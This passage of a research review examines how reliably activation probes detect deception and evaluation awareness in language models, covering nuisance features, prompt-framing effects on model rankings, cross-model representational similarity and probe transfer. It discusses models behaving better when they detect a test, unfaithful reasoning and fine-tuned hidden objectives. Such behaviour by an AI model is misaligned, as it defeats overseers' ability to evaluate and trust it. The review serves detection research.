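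The baseline's score also depends on which text it receives. In Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' training pairs, the statement is identical under both instructions, so a classifier given only the statement must score 0.5. A classifier also given the instruction can score 1.0, because the instruction reveals every label. Comparing the probe only with the first classifier would therefore make the probe look misleadingly impressive.

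### The cleanest examples can be the least useful

A probe can pass both of these checks and still fail on the cases it was meant for. Angdembay and colleagues found an example in unfaithful chain-of-thought reasoning, where the steps a model writes down did not produce its answer. Unfaithful reasoning is related to deception, and researchers studying it must also choose between instructing a model to do it and finding cases that arise in some other way.

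They built two kinds of training data. For the first, they gave models the correct answer to a math problem and told them to justify it, then compared the justifications with the models' reasoning on problems they had solved themselves. For the second, they hinted at the right answer to problems a model had got wrong, and kept the responses in which the model switched to that answer without mentioning the hint.

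The instructed data was the easiest to classify. Probes beat shuffled labels in all seven models tested, and baselines using surface features of the text were near chance in five of them. The researchers then tested the probes on reasoning that people had labeled as faithful or unfaithful. They separated right answers from wrong ones, because 69% of the unfaithful cases had wrong answers, and a probe could otherwise have scored well by detecting mistakes. These are the AUROCs for Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over layers:

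| Training data | Human-labeled cases, wrong answers | Human-labeled cases, right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed justification | 0.431 | 0.557 |
| Unmentioned hint | 0.616 | 0.555 |

Only the score of 0.616 was significantly above chance. Question difficulty doesn't seem to explain that result, because a probe given only the questions scored 0.646 on the hint data but 0.413 on the human-labeled cases.

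On Qwen-2.5-7B, probes trained on the math hints didn't transfer at all. In an exploratory test with hints on logic questions, the pattern reversed, and the probes transferred in Qwen but not in Llama. The best training data may therefore differ between families even for the same concept. However, the samples are small, and 0.616 is a weak result.

People who train deception probes on instructed lies have reason to worry, because the dataset of instructed lies looked good on every check except the one that used independently labeled cases.

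### Nuisances nobody has named

Balancing, erasure and editing all require researchers to identify the nuisance variable first. Suppose a probe computes T + 0.4N + 0.4M, where N is the length of the response and M is something nobody has thought of. If researchers remove N, editing the length will no longer change the score and the AUROC will be perfect, but the score will still depend on M as much as before. Klein therefore treats passing such tests as necessary but not sufficient for claiming that a probe measures a concept.

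Testing the probe on cases from a different source can expose M even if no one has identified it, as the human-labeled reasoning did. This works only if M doesn't also accompany the concept in the new cases. A failure shows only that something is wrong, possibly the new labels.

Researchers can also compare probes across model families. If a Llama probe and a Gemma probe have both passed the same tests, researchers can collect the responses that one scores as deceptive and the other as honest, and look for a common feature. Klein's results suggest that the two probes will often be influenced by a nuisance feature to different degrees, so it should show up in those responses. This method won't find a nuisance feature that influences both probes equally.

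## Can probe scores be used to compare models?

Researchers often treat a probe's AUROC as a property of the model and use it to compare models. The most thorough test of this practice concerns evaluation awareness, a model's internal representation that it is being tested. Safety researchers study evaluation awareness because a model that detects a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Two studies measured it in nearly the same way but reported opposite relationships with model size.

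### Two opposite trends

The method comes from *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, by Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025). They wrote 203 yes-or-no questions, such as "Are you aware you're undergoing an LLM evaluation?", and ran each through the model once with each answer filled in. At every layer, they took the difference between the average activations for the two answers to get a mean-difference direction. They scored 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset, which labels prompts as coming from testing or from real users, with these directions and kept the layer with the best AUROC.

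In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025), Chaudhary, Su and colleagues applied this method to 15 models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1, Phi-3 and GPT-OSS families, with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. Larger models had higher scores. The researchers left Qwen models out of the main analysis because the small ones scored unusually high, and they suspected that Qwen's training data included benchmark questions.

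Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, kept Qwen in the analysis and tested more sizes per family. In Gemma 2, AUROC fell from 0.756 at 2 billion parameters to 0.660 at 9 billion and 0.586 at 27 billion. In Qwen 2.5, it rose to 0.792 at 3 billion, dropped to 0.690 at 7 billion and then partly recovered. Across Manek's 11 models, the correlation between AUROC and the logarithm of size works out to about −0.55, compared with +0.60 for the 15 models that Chaudhary and colleagues tested.

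An earlier result gave reason to distrust both trends. Nguyen and colleagues had built probes for a single model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, from six sets of contrastive examples. The probes' AUROCs on the Situational Awareness prompts ranged from 0.642 to 0.829, a wider range than the whole decline across Manek's Gemma models.

### One model family, 36 pairs of framings

In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) measured how much of the score comes from the prompt's wording. He wrote six framings that tell the model it is being evaluated and six that tell it that it is deployed for ordinary use, then put each around identical task text. Pairing every evaluation framing with every deployment framing gave 36 directions per model, which he scored on the same 400 prompts. His score is the largest distance between AUROC and 0.5 at any layer, so AUROCs of 0.7 and 0.3 both count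 as 0.2.

The main results come from four Qwen2.5 models. The three examples below use the same evaluation framing, a notice that human supervisors are watching a trial, and differ only in their deployment framing.

| Deployment framing | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with log size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent partway through a user's job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| Model answering requests from an app | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
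| Private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

A researcher who happened to pick the first deployment framing would report that evaluation awareness grows with model size, but one who picked the third would report that it shrinks. Across all 36 pairs, the correlations ranged from −0.988 to +0.939, with 21 positive and 15 negative.

With only four models, extreme correlations are easy to get. The correlation of −0.82 comes almost entirely from the smallest model, since the other three have nearly equal scores. Noël calculates that if every slope were noise, there would still be an 83% chance that each evaluation framing had positive slopes with some deployment framings and negative slopes with others. The better evidence is that the slopes were repeatable. When he split the scoring prompts in half and refitted each pair's slope on both halves, the two sets of slopes had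 a correlation of 0.776, or 0.874 after a correction for the smaller samples. So each pair of framings produces its own trend on these four models, but the trend might not continue with more model sizes.

The signs also varied in two other series of models. Correlations ranged from −0.622 to +0.999 across six sizes of Qwen3 and from −0.843 to +0.995 across four sizes of OLMo 2, a family from another developer. The correlation was positive for 67% of Qwen3 pairs and 83% of OLMo 2 pairs, so a researcher using only one pair would get a negative correlation about a third of the time with Qwen3 and a sixth of the time with OLMo 2.

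Noël also compared directions within each of ten models from four families. The cosine is meaningful here because both directions come from the same model. Two directions built from the same pair of framings on different halves of the task texts had an average cosine of 0.9995. Directions from different pairs had an average cosine of 0.375, an angle of about 68°.

The first of those figures is so high partly because every example uses the same framing text, and a single task text was enough to recover nearly the whole direction. With the questions Manek used, which vary in wording, directions from different halves had a cosine of 0.931. Even compared with that lower figure, changing the framing changes the direction much more than changing the examples does.

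Noël concludes that framing caused the published disagreement about size, and notes that both published correlations fall inside his range. This is weak evidence, because a range from −0.988 to +0.939 would contain almost any correlation. More importantly, Manek built probes from the same set of questions as Chaudhary and colleagues, so different questions can't explain why they disagreed. They did test different models, since the only families in both studies were Gemma and Llama, and the studies used different generations of each.

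They may also have processed the prompts differently. Noël wrote 12 versions of the scoring procedure that all fit a published description but differ in details such as which layers to count and whether to include whitespace tokens. These details accounted for 27.5% of the variance in scores, more than any other single source. Chaudhary and colleagues had already found that AUROCs on GPT-OSS-20B differed substantially across three chat templates, the formatting that marks who is speaking.

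### How reliable is a score from one framing?

Psychologists address this problem with generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and two colleagues introduced in 1963. Suppose teachers grade students' essays. A grade depends on the student, the teacher and the essay topic. Psychologists call sources of variation such as teachers and topics facets. They estimate how much each facet contributes to the variation in grades, then use those estimates to predict how reliable the grades would be with more teachers or topics. Noël treats models as the students, and framings and scoring prompts as facets.

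A new framing can change how models rank if it affects their scores differently. Suppose model A scores 0.20 and model B scores 0.10. A framing that adds 0.05 to both scores leaves A ahead. But if the framing gives A 0.10 and B 0.20, the ranking reverses, and applying the same correction to both scores won't restore it. Statisticians call this second kind of effect an interaction between model and framing.

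The reliability of a ranking is

reliability = M / (M + F/k + P/n + R/(kn))

where:

- M is the variance between models once framings and prompts have been averaged out.
- F is the variance from models responding differently to different framings.
- P is the variance from models responding differently to different scoring prompts.
- R is whatever variation remains.
- k is the number of framings, and n is the number of batches of scoring prompts.

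A reliability of 1 means that the models would keep the same ranking under new framings and prompts, and 0 means that the ranking carries no information about the models.

Take invented values of M = 2, F = 6, P = 1 and R = 1.

| Framings (k) | Batches of prompts (n) | Calculation | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 / (2 + 6 + 1 + 1) | 0.20 |
| 1 | 10 | 2 / (2 + 6 + 0.1 + 0.1) | 0.24 |
| 10 | 1 | 2 / (2 + 0.6 + 1 + 0.1) | 0.54 |
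| 10 | 10 | 2 / (2 + 0.6 + 0.1 + 0.01) | 0.74 |

Using ten times as many prompts barely raises the reliability, because it shrinks P and R but leaves F at 6. Even with unlimited prompts, the reliability could not exceed 2 / (2 + 6) = 0.25. Using ten times as many framings does shrink F.

The real figures for the four Qwen2.5 models were worse than these. Differences between models accounted for 0.8% of the variance, and a ranking from one pair of framings had a reliability of 0.018. F was 13.4 times P, so unlimited scoring prompts would raise the reliability only to 0.021, while unlimited framings would raise it to 0.541. The smallest model scored highest under 11 of the 36 pairs of framings, and the largest under 14.

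Noël estimates that it takes about nine framings to reach a reliability of 0.80, a common standard. This assumes that the models really differ as much as their published scores do, which span 0.102 across the four models. The models' averages over all 36 pairs span only 0.023. If those averages are closer to the truth, adding framings alone would never raise reliability to 0.80 with the prompts he used. In OLMo 2, where the models differed more, the same formula gave an estimate of ten framings without that assumption.

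To compare families, Noël ran a similar analysis on seven models from Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2. Some framings produced relatively higher scores for some families, which accounted for 9.3% of the variance. The estimated reliability of comparing families with one pair of framings was 0.00002. When he added three models from a fourth family, SmolLM2, the estimate rose to 0.640. Noël rejects the higher figure because all the SmolLM2 models have fewer than 2 billion parameters, so a difference in size can look like a difference between families.

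The lower figure may also be unreliable, because Gemma 2 has no separate place for system instructions. Noël had to put its framings in the user's message, which may explain some of the apparent difference between families. Adding one family can move the estimate from almost zero to 0.640, so there are probably too few families to conclude much from either number.

### Scores from directions with no information

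Averaging over framings would make a ranking repeatable, but the repeatable part might reflect the wording of the scoring prompts rather than evaluation awareness. The prompts labeled as testing are mostly synthetic multiple-choice questions, while those labeled as deployment are real user requests. Noël trained a classifier on word counts alone, and it separated the two kinds with an AUROC of 0.993 on held-out prompts. Words like "choice" and "would" indicated testing, while "write" and "message" indicated deployment. Prompt length alone gave an AUROC of only 0.595.

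Unlike the probes, the word classifier was trained on the labels of these prompts, so its higher AUROC doesn't make it a better detector of evaluation awareness. Its score does show that a probe could score well here by responding to the multiple-choice format.

Probes can learn format. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026), a probe for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct trained on benchmark questions and ordinary chat flagged 94.5% of real users' requests as evaluations after another model had rewritten them as benchmark items. When the training data included both testing and ordinary use in both formats, the figure fell to 7.2%. A probe trained on no examples about testing can also do well on the Situational Awareness prompts. Nguyen and colleagues built one of their six probes from true-or-false questions about facts, such as whether cells are the units of life. Its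 AUROC was 0.795, compared with 0.816 for the probe built from questions about being evaluated.

Noël then checked what a meaningless direction would score, using a version of the control tasks described earlier. For each question i in the released set, let aᵢ and bᵢ be the activations with the two different answers. The usual direction averages aᵢ − bᵢ over all questions. The control direction is

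d = (1/N) Σ sᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ)

where N is the number of questions and each sᵢ is randomly +1 or −1. The random signs cancel anything that consistently distinguishes the "evaluation" answers, but the activations, layers and scoring procedure stay the same.

He ran this control on four Qwen2.5 models, using each of the two prompt layouts in Manek's released code. On average, the meaningless directions scored 70% to 116% of the published scores. For Qwen2.5-7B, the published score was 0.190, while the control averaged 0.220 with one layout and 0.203 with the other. For the 0.5B model, the published score was about two standard deviations above the control average with one layout but only 0.18 standard deviations above it with the other. The released code doesn't record which layout produced the published scores.

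Nguyen and colleagues had also tried random directions on their Llama model and got an AUROC of just 0.517. Their result probably differs from Noël's because they kept the random directions at the layer already chosen for the real probe. Noël used the best layer for each direction and also counted ranking the prompts backwards, as in the score he was checking. Taking the best of 24 to 36 layers gives a meaningless direction many chances to score well.

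In the seven-model analysis, subtracting the control's average score and dividing by its spread raised reliability from 0.123 to 0.484. But two of the four Qwen2.5 models then had average scores below zero, meaning that their probes did worse than meaningless directions. The adjusted scores were therefore partly a reliable measure of how far each model's probe fell short.

The control gave similar results for refusal, which was tested with harmful and harmless instructions. Only three of 11 combinations of model and concept beat their control by two standard deviations. The refusal probes had AUROCs near 1.0, which left them little room to do better than the control.

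### Which published claims survived?

The trend with model size that Chaudhary and colleagues reported remained after the one correction Noël could apply. Models with more layers have more chances to get a high score by luck, which could create a false trend. When Noël removed the score expected from choosing the best layer, the correlation fell only from +0.600 to +0.561. He could not run the random-sign control on their models, which would have meant running 15 models of up to 70 billion parameters, and he did not try other framings on them.

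The trend Chaudhary and colleagues reported also depends on leaving out Qwen, which did not follow it. They suspected that small Qwen models scored high because their training data was contaminated. They may be right, but contamination should raise those scores under any framing, and in Noël's data the small Qwen2.5 models outscored the large ones under exactly half of the 36 pairs.

Manek's main claim was that the best layer to probe shifts with model size. In Qwen 2.5, it was near the end of the network in the 1.5B and 3B models and near the beginning in the 14B and 32B models. Noël resampled the examples and found that the best layer varied over 26% of the network's depth in the median case and 83% in the worst, because many layers score almost equally well. He concludes that the data can't establish the shift. He accepts that it may still be real, and a move from 97% to 3% of the way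 through the network is much larger than the median variation.

Two of the released data files appear to have layers and prompts swapped. It is still unclear which arrangement the researchers intended, and that determines whether a published trend is positive or negative.

Noël's estimates are also uncertain. The reliability of 0.018 rests on four models from one family. When he refitted the analysis to compare it with the other series, reliability was 0.012 for Qwen2.5, 0.067 for Qwen3 (0.053 with its reasoning template) and 0.263 for OLMo 2. All are far below 0.80, but the OLMo 2 figure is more than 20 times the Qwen2.5 figure. The estimates also depend on the framings, which he wrote himself and made diverse. If other researchers' framings were more alike, F would be smaller and a single framing would be more reliable.

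### Do other measures rank the models the same way?

Probe scores can disagree with a model's behavior, which is a reason to doubt that they measure how aware the model is of being tested. Manek asked each model directly whether the same 400 prompts came from an evaluation. Llama 3.2 1B had the best probe of all 11 models, with an AUROC of 0.873, but its answers were right only 50.8% of the time, and 40% of its responses were unusable. Gemma 2 2B had a weaker probe, at 0.756, but the most accurate answers, at 77.0%.

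*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) compared probe scores with what six newer models wrote, using one pair of framings, "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". Every model's probe had an AUROC above 0.7 at its best layer, but the correlation between a prompt's probe score and how clearly the model mentioned being tested never exceeded 0.19 in absolute value. For four of the six models, random directions did at least as well.

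Even so, pushing activations along the probe's direction made the steered models mention evaluation more often. The direction therefore affects this behavior, although the probe's score does little to predict which prompts will produce it.

In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied 37 open models and found that the ability to recognize evaluation transcripts rose by only about 0.07 AUROC for each tenfold increase in size. They also compared several measures, including how well models recognized tests and how much their safety behavior changed when a prompt mentioned a test. Only one of the 15 correlations between measures was statistically significant. If the measures track different things, adding more framings would not settle a ranking of models by "evaluation awareness".

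### What this means for ranking models by deception

Suppose a researcher builds a deception probe for each model from one pair of instructions and gets an AUROC of 0.92 on Llama and 0.85 on Gemma. These scores aren't good evidence that Llama's lies are easier to detect, because another pair of instructions might reverse the order. Even a reliable AUROC would measure only how well a probe separates a model's lies from its honest answers, not how often the model lies, so a model that rarely lies could have a higher AUROC than one that lies constantly.

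Noël tested only evaluation awareness and refusal, so the severity of the problem for deception is unknown. Natarajan and colleagues' variance analysis of deception probes can't measure it, because they analyzed Gemma and Llama separately and so didn't estimate F. Cooney and colleagues did find, for Gemma 4 31B, that changing the lie detector can change a model's rank.

Deception probes might do better, for two reasons. The best ones have reached AUROCs above 0.95, whereas the Qwen2.5 scores in the framing table correspond to AUROCs of 0.63 to 0.75, not far from what meaningless directions can reach. Researchers can also test deception probes by comparing lies the models wrote themselves with honest answers in the same format, rather than comparing multiple-choice questions with chat.

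Finding out would take an experiment like Noël's with about ten honest and ten dishonest instructions, run on several families that each include small and large models. Each model would need its own checked set of lies and honest answers, and the researchers would need to report the score for every pair of instructions alongside a random-sign control. If F were small compared with M, one pair of instructions would be enough to rank the models. If F were large, the researchers could look at which instructions favored which families, which might show where the families' probes measure different things.

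## Do different models represent concepts in similar ways?

Ranking models by probe scores is weak evidence of whether they represent deception alike. Researchers have also studied, without probes, whether separately trained models arrange the same inputs in similar ways. If they do, it is more plausible that Llama and Gemma share a concept of deception, although most of the evidence comes from images, captions and single words.

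### Comparing models without shared coordinates

Researchers can compare two models by running the same inputs through both and recording, for each model, the distance between the activations for every pair of inputs. These distances can be compared even though the models' coordinates can't, because rotating a model's activation space doesn't change the distances, and each model's table of distances has one row per input, whatever the model's width.

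Here are invented activations for four responses in three models:

| Response | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lie about fraud | (1, 2) | (−2, 1) | (1, 2) |
| Honest answer about fraud | (1, −2) | (2, 1) | (1, −2) |
| Lie about the weather | (−1, 2) | (−2, −1) | (−1, −2) |
| Honest answer about the weather | (−1, −2) | (2, −1) | (−1, 2) |

Suppose three models each represent a response with two coordinates. Model A's first coordinate stores the topic, and its second stores whether the response is a lie. Model B's representation is the same as A's but rotated by 90 degrees. Model C stores the topic as A does, but its second coordinate stores whether the response is long. Among the example responses, the lie about fraud and the honest answer about the weather are long.

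In both A and B, the lie about fraud is 2 units from the lie about the weather, 4 from the honest answer about fraud and 4.47 from the honest answer about the weather. In C, those distances are 4.47, 4 and 2. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares two such sets of distances by correlating them.

Centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) introduced for neural networks in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, uses dot products instead of distances:

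CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

X and Y hold the two models' activations, with one row per input and each column's average subtracted. ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of M. For A and B, the entries of XᵀY are 0, 4, −16 and 0, so the numerator is 272. The denominator is √272 × √272 = 272, which gives a CKA of 1. For A and C, the only nonzero entry of XᵀY is 4, so the numerator is 16 and CKA is 16/272, or about 0.06.

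Nearest-neighbor overlap ignores the size of the distances and asks only which inputs are closest:

overlap = (1/n) Σ |Nᵢ(X) ∩ Nᵢ(Y)| / k

Nᵢ(X) is the set of the k inputs nearest to input i in one model, and n is the number of inputs. With k = 1, each lie's nearest neighbor in A and B is the other lie, and the overlap between A and B is 1. In C, the lie about fraud is nearest to the honest answer about the weather, and the overlap with A is 0.

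All three measures ignore rotation. Some others also ignore stretching and shearing, which can make them useless on small samples. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) points out that when activations have at least as many dimensions as there are inputs, a measure that ignores every invertible linear map generally can't distinguish any two models. Apollo Research's 306 pairs give 612 examples, and Llama's activations have 8,192 dimensions, so some linear map could perfectly match Llama's activations on those examples to the activations of a model that had nothing in common with Llama.

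### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

The best-known paper claiming that models are converging, *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), proposes that networks trained on different data, even on images and text, are approaching one shared statistical model of reality. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks had representations more similar to one another. Better language models also had representations of captions that were more similar to vision models' representations of the matching pictures.

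They give several reasons to expect this. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, and a larger model is more likely to find the best of them. They also prove a result for contrastive learners, which train by telling apart things that occur together from things that don't. Under idealized conditions, such a learner ends up with

f(a)·f(b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))] + constant

where f(a) is the vector for a and P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur together. If storms and floods occur together four times as often as chance, their dot product is log 4 plus the constant. The table of dot products then depends on the world rather than on the network's design.

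The proof requires every kind of data to contain the same information, and Huh and colleagues accept that a picture can't convey something like "I believe in the freedom of speech". This matters less when comparing Llama with Gemma, because language models are mostly trained on similar text. But the argument concerns what models learn about the world, so it gives a reason to expect similar representations of stories about liars, which appear in everyone's training data. It gives much less reason to expect similar internal states when models deceive users, because those states probably also depend on how each developer trained its model to behave.

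The measured similarity was also modest. The highest overlap between language and vision models was 0.16 out of 1, and Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference. With CKA they found only a "very weak trend", as *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes.

### Scores that rise without any real similarity

Wide models can look similar by chance. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that CKA between unrelated representations grows with the ratio of width to the number of inputs. For two sets of independent random numbers with n rows and d columns, CKA is about d / (n + d), which is 0.89 for 1,024 inputs and a width of 8,192. Real activations vary mainly along fewer directions, so the inflation is usually smaller. For nearest-neighbor overlap with k neighbors, the score expected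 by chance is only k / (n − 1) whatever the width, or about 0.01 for 10 neighbors among 1,024 inputs.

A second problem is that researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 40-layer models have 1,600 pairs of layers, so a pair could score high by chance. Choosing the best layer also raised the scores of Noël's meaningless directions.

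Gröger and colleagues correct for both by shuffling which caption goes with which picture and repeating the whole procedure, including the search for the best layers. If c is the score that only 5% of shuffles exceed, the corrected score is (raw score − c) / (1 − c), or zero if that is negative. A raw score of 0.50 with c = 0.40 becomes 0.17.

They applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. CKA's correlation with the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction, while the correlation for nearest-neighbor overlap stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models are converging on which inputs are neighbors, but not on the overall arrangement of inputs or the exact distances between them.

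*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that comparing CKA with neighbor overlap tests two things at once, since CKA is both more global and more sensitive to distances. The paper introduces a global measure that ignores distances, using the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs. These links also matched increasingly across models. Agreement weakened both locally and globally when the distances had to match too. Two models could therefore represent the same responses as similar and still need different alarm thresholds.

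Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, found that even the agreement about neighbors is coarse. The overlap between a vision model's 10 nearest neighbors and a language model's was 0.135 with 1,024 image–caption pairs and 0.008 with 15 million. In a small collection, both models might match a photo of a car to the only other car, but in a large one, the vision model finds a car in the same pose while the language model finds a caption about the same make. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) replies that the overlap fell at least partly because matching the 10 nearest neighbors is a stricter test when there are more inputs. That is true, but pairs of language models and pairs of vision models kept overlaps of 0.35 to 0.62 under the same test.

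Most of this dispute is therefore about comparing images with text. Koepke and colleagues found that six language models from different families ranked the distances between captions within a category almost identically (RSA correlations of 0.94 to 0.98). Subtler relationships may be less consistent. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (Cardenas Piepereit, 2026) tested whether models represent synonyms alike when the wording disguises the link, and found a robust signal in only one of four models.

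### Agreement up to a rotation

Models with similarly arranged representations may not use them in similar ways. In November 2026, Murphy and Brostow tested this in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* with 23 language models from the Pythia, Qwen3, OLMo-2, Llama-3 and Gemma-3 families. For each word, they calculated the direction in a layer that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word, at that point and later in the text. To do this, they traced the effect of small changes through the remaining layers and averaged over many passages.

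The researchers compared the directions for 1,456 words using a version of CKA that corrects for the chance similarity described above. The average similarity between models from different families rose from 0.50 in the first layer to 0.78 in late layers. It was 0.002 when they shuffled the words. Some of the similarity comes from the final step that turns activations into words, which gave 0.64 on its own. Similarity rose with model size up to about 1 billion parameters and then leveled off.

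Murphy and Brostow then looked for a single rotation that best aligned one model's word directions with another's. They fitted it on 6,000 words and tested it on 300 others. Steering a model toward "dog" should also make "puppy" more likely than "carburetor", so they checked whether a rotated direction had the same side effects as the receiving model's own direction for that word. The rank correlation between the two sets of side effects was 0.78 in middle layers and 0.72 in late ones. The best linear map, which can also stretch and shear, reached 0.85 and 0.78, so the rotation's correlations were about 92% as high.

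The models' word directions are approximately rotations of one another. This is a much stronger result than showing that some linear map relates them, because a rotation preserves all angles and relative lengths. On a scale where 1 means an exact rotation, the models scored 0.77 in late layers, compared with 0.40 for shuffled words.

Theory doesn't fully explain the result. In *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026), Balestriero and LeCun prove that the representations of one class of self-supervised models should be the same up to a rotation if their training data describe the same world. Language models are trained to predict the next token, and Murphy and Brostow note that the known theorems for such training guarantee a match only up to an invertible linear map.

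The results for words like "dog" also may not extend to deception. The main tests used single words and base models, which have not been trained to act as assistants. The direction for the word "deception" is the one that makes a model more likely to write "deception". A model that is deceiving someone is not necessarily more likely to write that word, so its deceptive state could lie along a different direction, which the rotation might not map to the other model. Whether a rotation can transfer a probe between models needs to be tested separately.

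### Do sparse-autoencoder features recur?

A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and rebuilds each activation as a sum of a few of them. This lets researchers compare models one feature at a time. Some features respond to recognizable things, such as a place name or a tone of voice. To match features across two models, researchers run the same text through both and pair the features whose activity is most strongly correlated.

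Features found by sparse autoencoders often fail to recur even within one model. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained several autoencoders on the same activations from different random starting points. The share of features that recurred ranged from about 6% to over 70%, depending on the model and layer. So if a Llama feature has no match in Gemma, the cause may be the autoencoders rather than a difference between the models.

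*SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) avoids the matching step by training one dictionary for four models of about 1 billion parameters, from the Qwen3, Llama-3.2, OLMo-2 and Gemma-3 families. The shared dictionary explained 96.6% as much variance as separate dictionaries did. Of the 128 most active features in each model for the same piece of text, an average of 59 were common to all four. The typical feature's activity correlated at 0.785 between models, 1.8 times the figure for separate dictionaries matched afterwards.

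This agreement comes partly from training, which optimizes each model's features to reconstruct the other models' activations. Ognev and colleagues also froze the dictionary and attached models it had not been trained on, which worked nearly as well as giving each model its own dictionary. The features' roles matched less closely across models than their activity did. Scores for how a feature relates to the model's input and output had average correlations of 0.52 and 0.48 between models.

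Particular concepts were harder to find than one would expect from these averages. Ognev and colleagues searched for 13 families of concepts from earlier research, using eight matched pairs of texts per family. A feature had to respond in the right direction in all four models, and its strongest responses to new text had to fit the concept. Most candidates failed, some because they responded to a topic that accompanied the concept. Six features passed, including one for positive or negative evaluation that worked in two languages.

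There is less evidence on safety-related features, and some of it suggests that models don't always share them. In *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, Wu and Che (2026) trained a shared dictionary on four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters each and used it to reconstruct the activations of a fifth. The dictionary left 59% of the variance unexplained when the fifth model was Mistral and 73% when it was Qwen, compared with 31 to 53% for the models used in training.

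They then trained a second dictionary on what the first had missed. When they fine-tuned Mistral and Qwen to pursue hidden objectives, such as promoting a fictional dessert brand, the top-ranked feature in the second dictionary was always the planted objective. In the ordinary Qwen model, the second dictionary included a group of features about emergency powers and media shutdowns during unrest, and steering along them changed how Qwen framed political questions.

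The planted objectives had to fall outside the shared features, because those features are calculated from the other models' activations and those models had no such objective. The Qwen result is more informative because it involves a disposition that nobody planted. A shared dictionary could miss a disposition that one developer's training produced, even when the dictionary reconstructs most of the model well.

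### Overall similarity and a single concept

Similarity measures give the most weight to whatever varies most. Take models A and C from the table above and multiply their topic coordinates by 20, so that the lie about fraud becomes (20, 2) in both. The second coordinates stay the same, with A storing deception and C storing length. The only nonzero entry of XᵀY is now 1,600, and

CKA = 1,600² / (1,600² + 16²) = 0.9999

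In both models, each response's nearest neighbor is now the other response on the same topic, so the overlap is also 1. Yet a linear probe for deception works perfectly on A and performs at chance on C, with an AUROC of exactly 0.5 whichever direction it uses. Gröger and colleagues' correction wouldn't reveal the problem, because both models really do group the responses by topic.

Real comparisons can be nearly this lopsided. In Koepke and colleagues' comparison of photos and captions, three directions carried 80% of the weight in CKA. The vision and language models' distance tables had a correlation of 0.75 when only those three were used, which fell to 0.55 as the researchers added the remaining directions. Deception could easily be among the smaller directions. In the Gemma 3 models Kumar studied, a smaller source of variation separated honest from deceptive text better than the largest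 one did.

A high overall similarity score between two models makes a shared concept of deception possible, and perhaps likely if models learn most things alike, but it isn't evidence about deception in particular. A low score doesn't rule out a shared concept, since they could still represent deception similarly even if they represent almost everything else differently.

Even if a direction matched across two models, its meaning would still be uncertain. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that measures based on covariance can't settle what a representation is about. For example, if both models have a state that is active during both lies and fiction, their activations will match whether we call that state "lying" or "saying something untrue for any reason".

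A more targeted comparison would remove the topic first. Subtracting each honest response from the lie on the same topic gives (0, 4) for both topics in A, but (0, 4) and (0, −4) in C, which reveals the mismatch that CKA missed. Researchers could do this with real models by comparing the table of these differences in Llama with the one in Gemma. They would use lies that have been checked and match the responses in each pair on irrelevant features such as length.

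## How can a probe be moved from one model to another, and what survives?

A more direct test for a single concept is to build a probe on one model, the source, and see whether it works on another, the target, without retraining. The two models use different coordinates, so researchers first have to relate their activation spaces. Two methods do this with anchors, which are inputs that both models process, and neither method needs labeled examples from the target.

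### Relative representations

Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, proposed describing each example by its similarity to the anchors instead of by its coordinates. To move a probe this way, researchers:

1. Choose k anchors, a₁ to aₖ, and run them through both models.
2. Run a new example x through a model and compute the cosine between its activation h(x) and each anchor's activation in that model.
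3. List the k cosines in a fixed order: r(x) = (cos(h(x), h(a₁)), …, cos(h(x), h(aₖ))).
4. Train the probe on these lists in the source model, then apply it unchanged to the target's lists.

With 300 anchors, the list has 300 numbers whatever the model's width. Rotating, reflecting or rescaling a model's activations doesn't change the cosines. Shifting all the activations by the same amount does, so it can help to subtract the average anchor activation first.

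Take the two-dimensional example from the start of the report, in which model B is model A rotated by a quarter turn. Suppose three anchors have the activations (4, 2), (0, 2) and (2, −1) in A, and therefore (−2, 4), (−2, 0) and (1, 2) in B. Their averages are (2, 1) in A and (−1, 2) in B. Subtracting these averages from the four test examples gives:

| Example | Centered activation in A | Centered activation in B | Cosines with the three anchors, in both models |
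|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive 1 | (1, −1) | (1, 1) | 0.32, −0.95, 0.71 |
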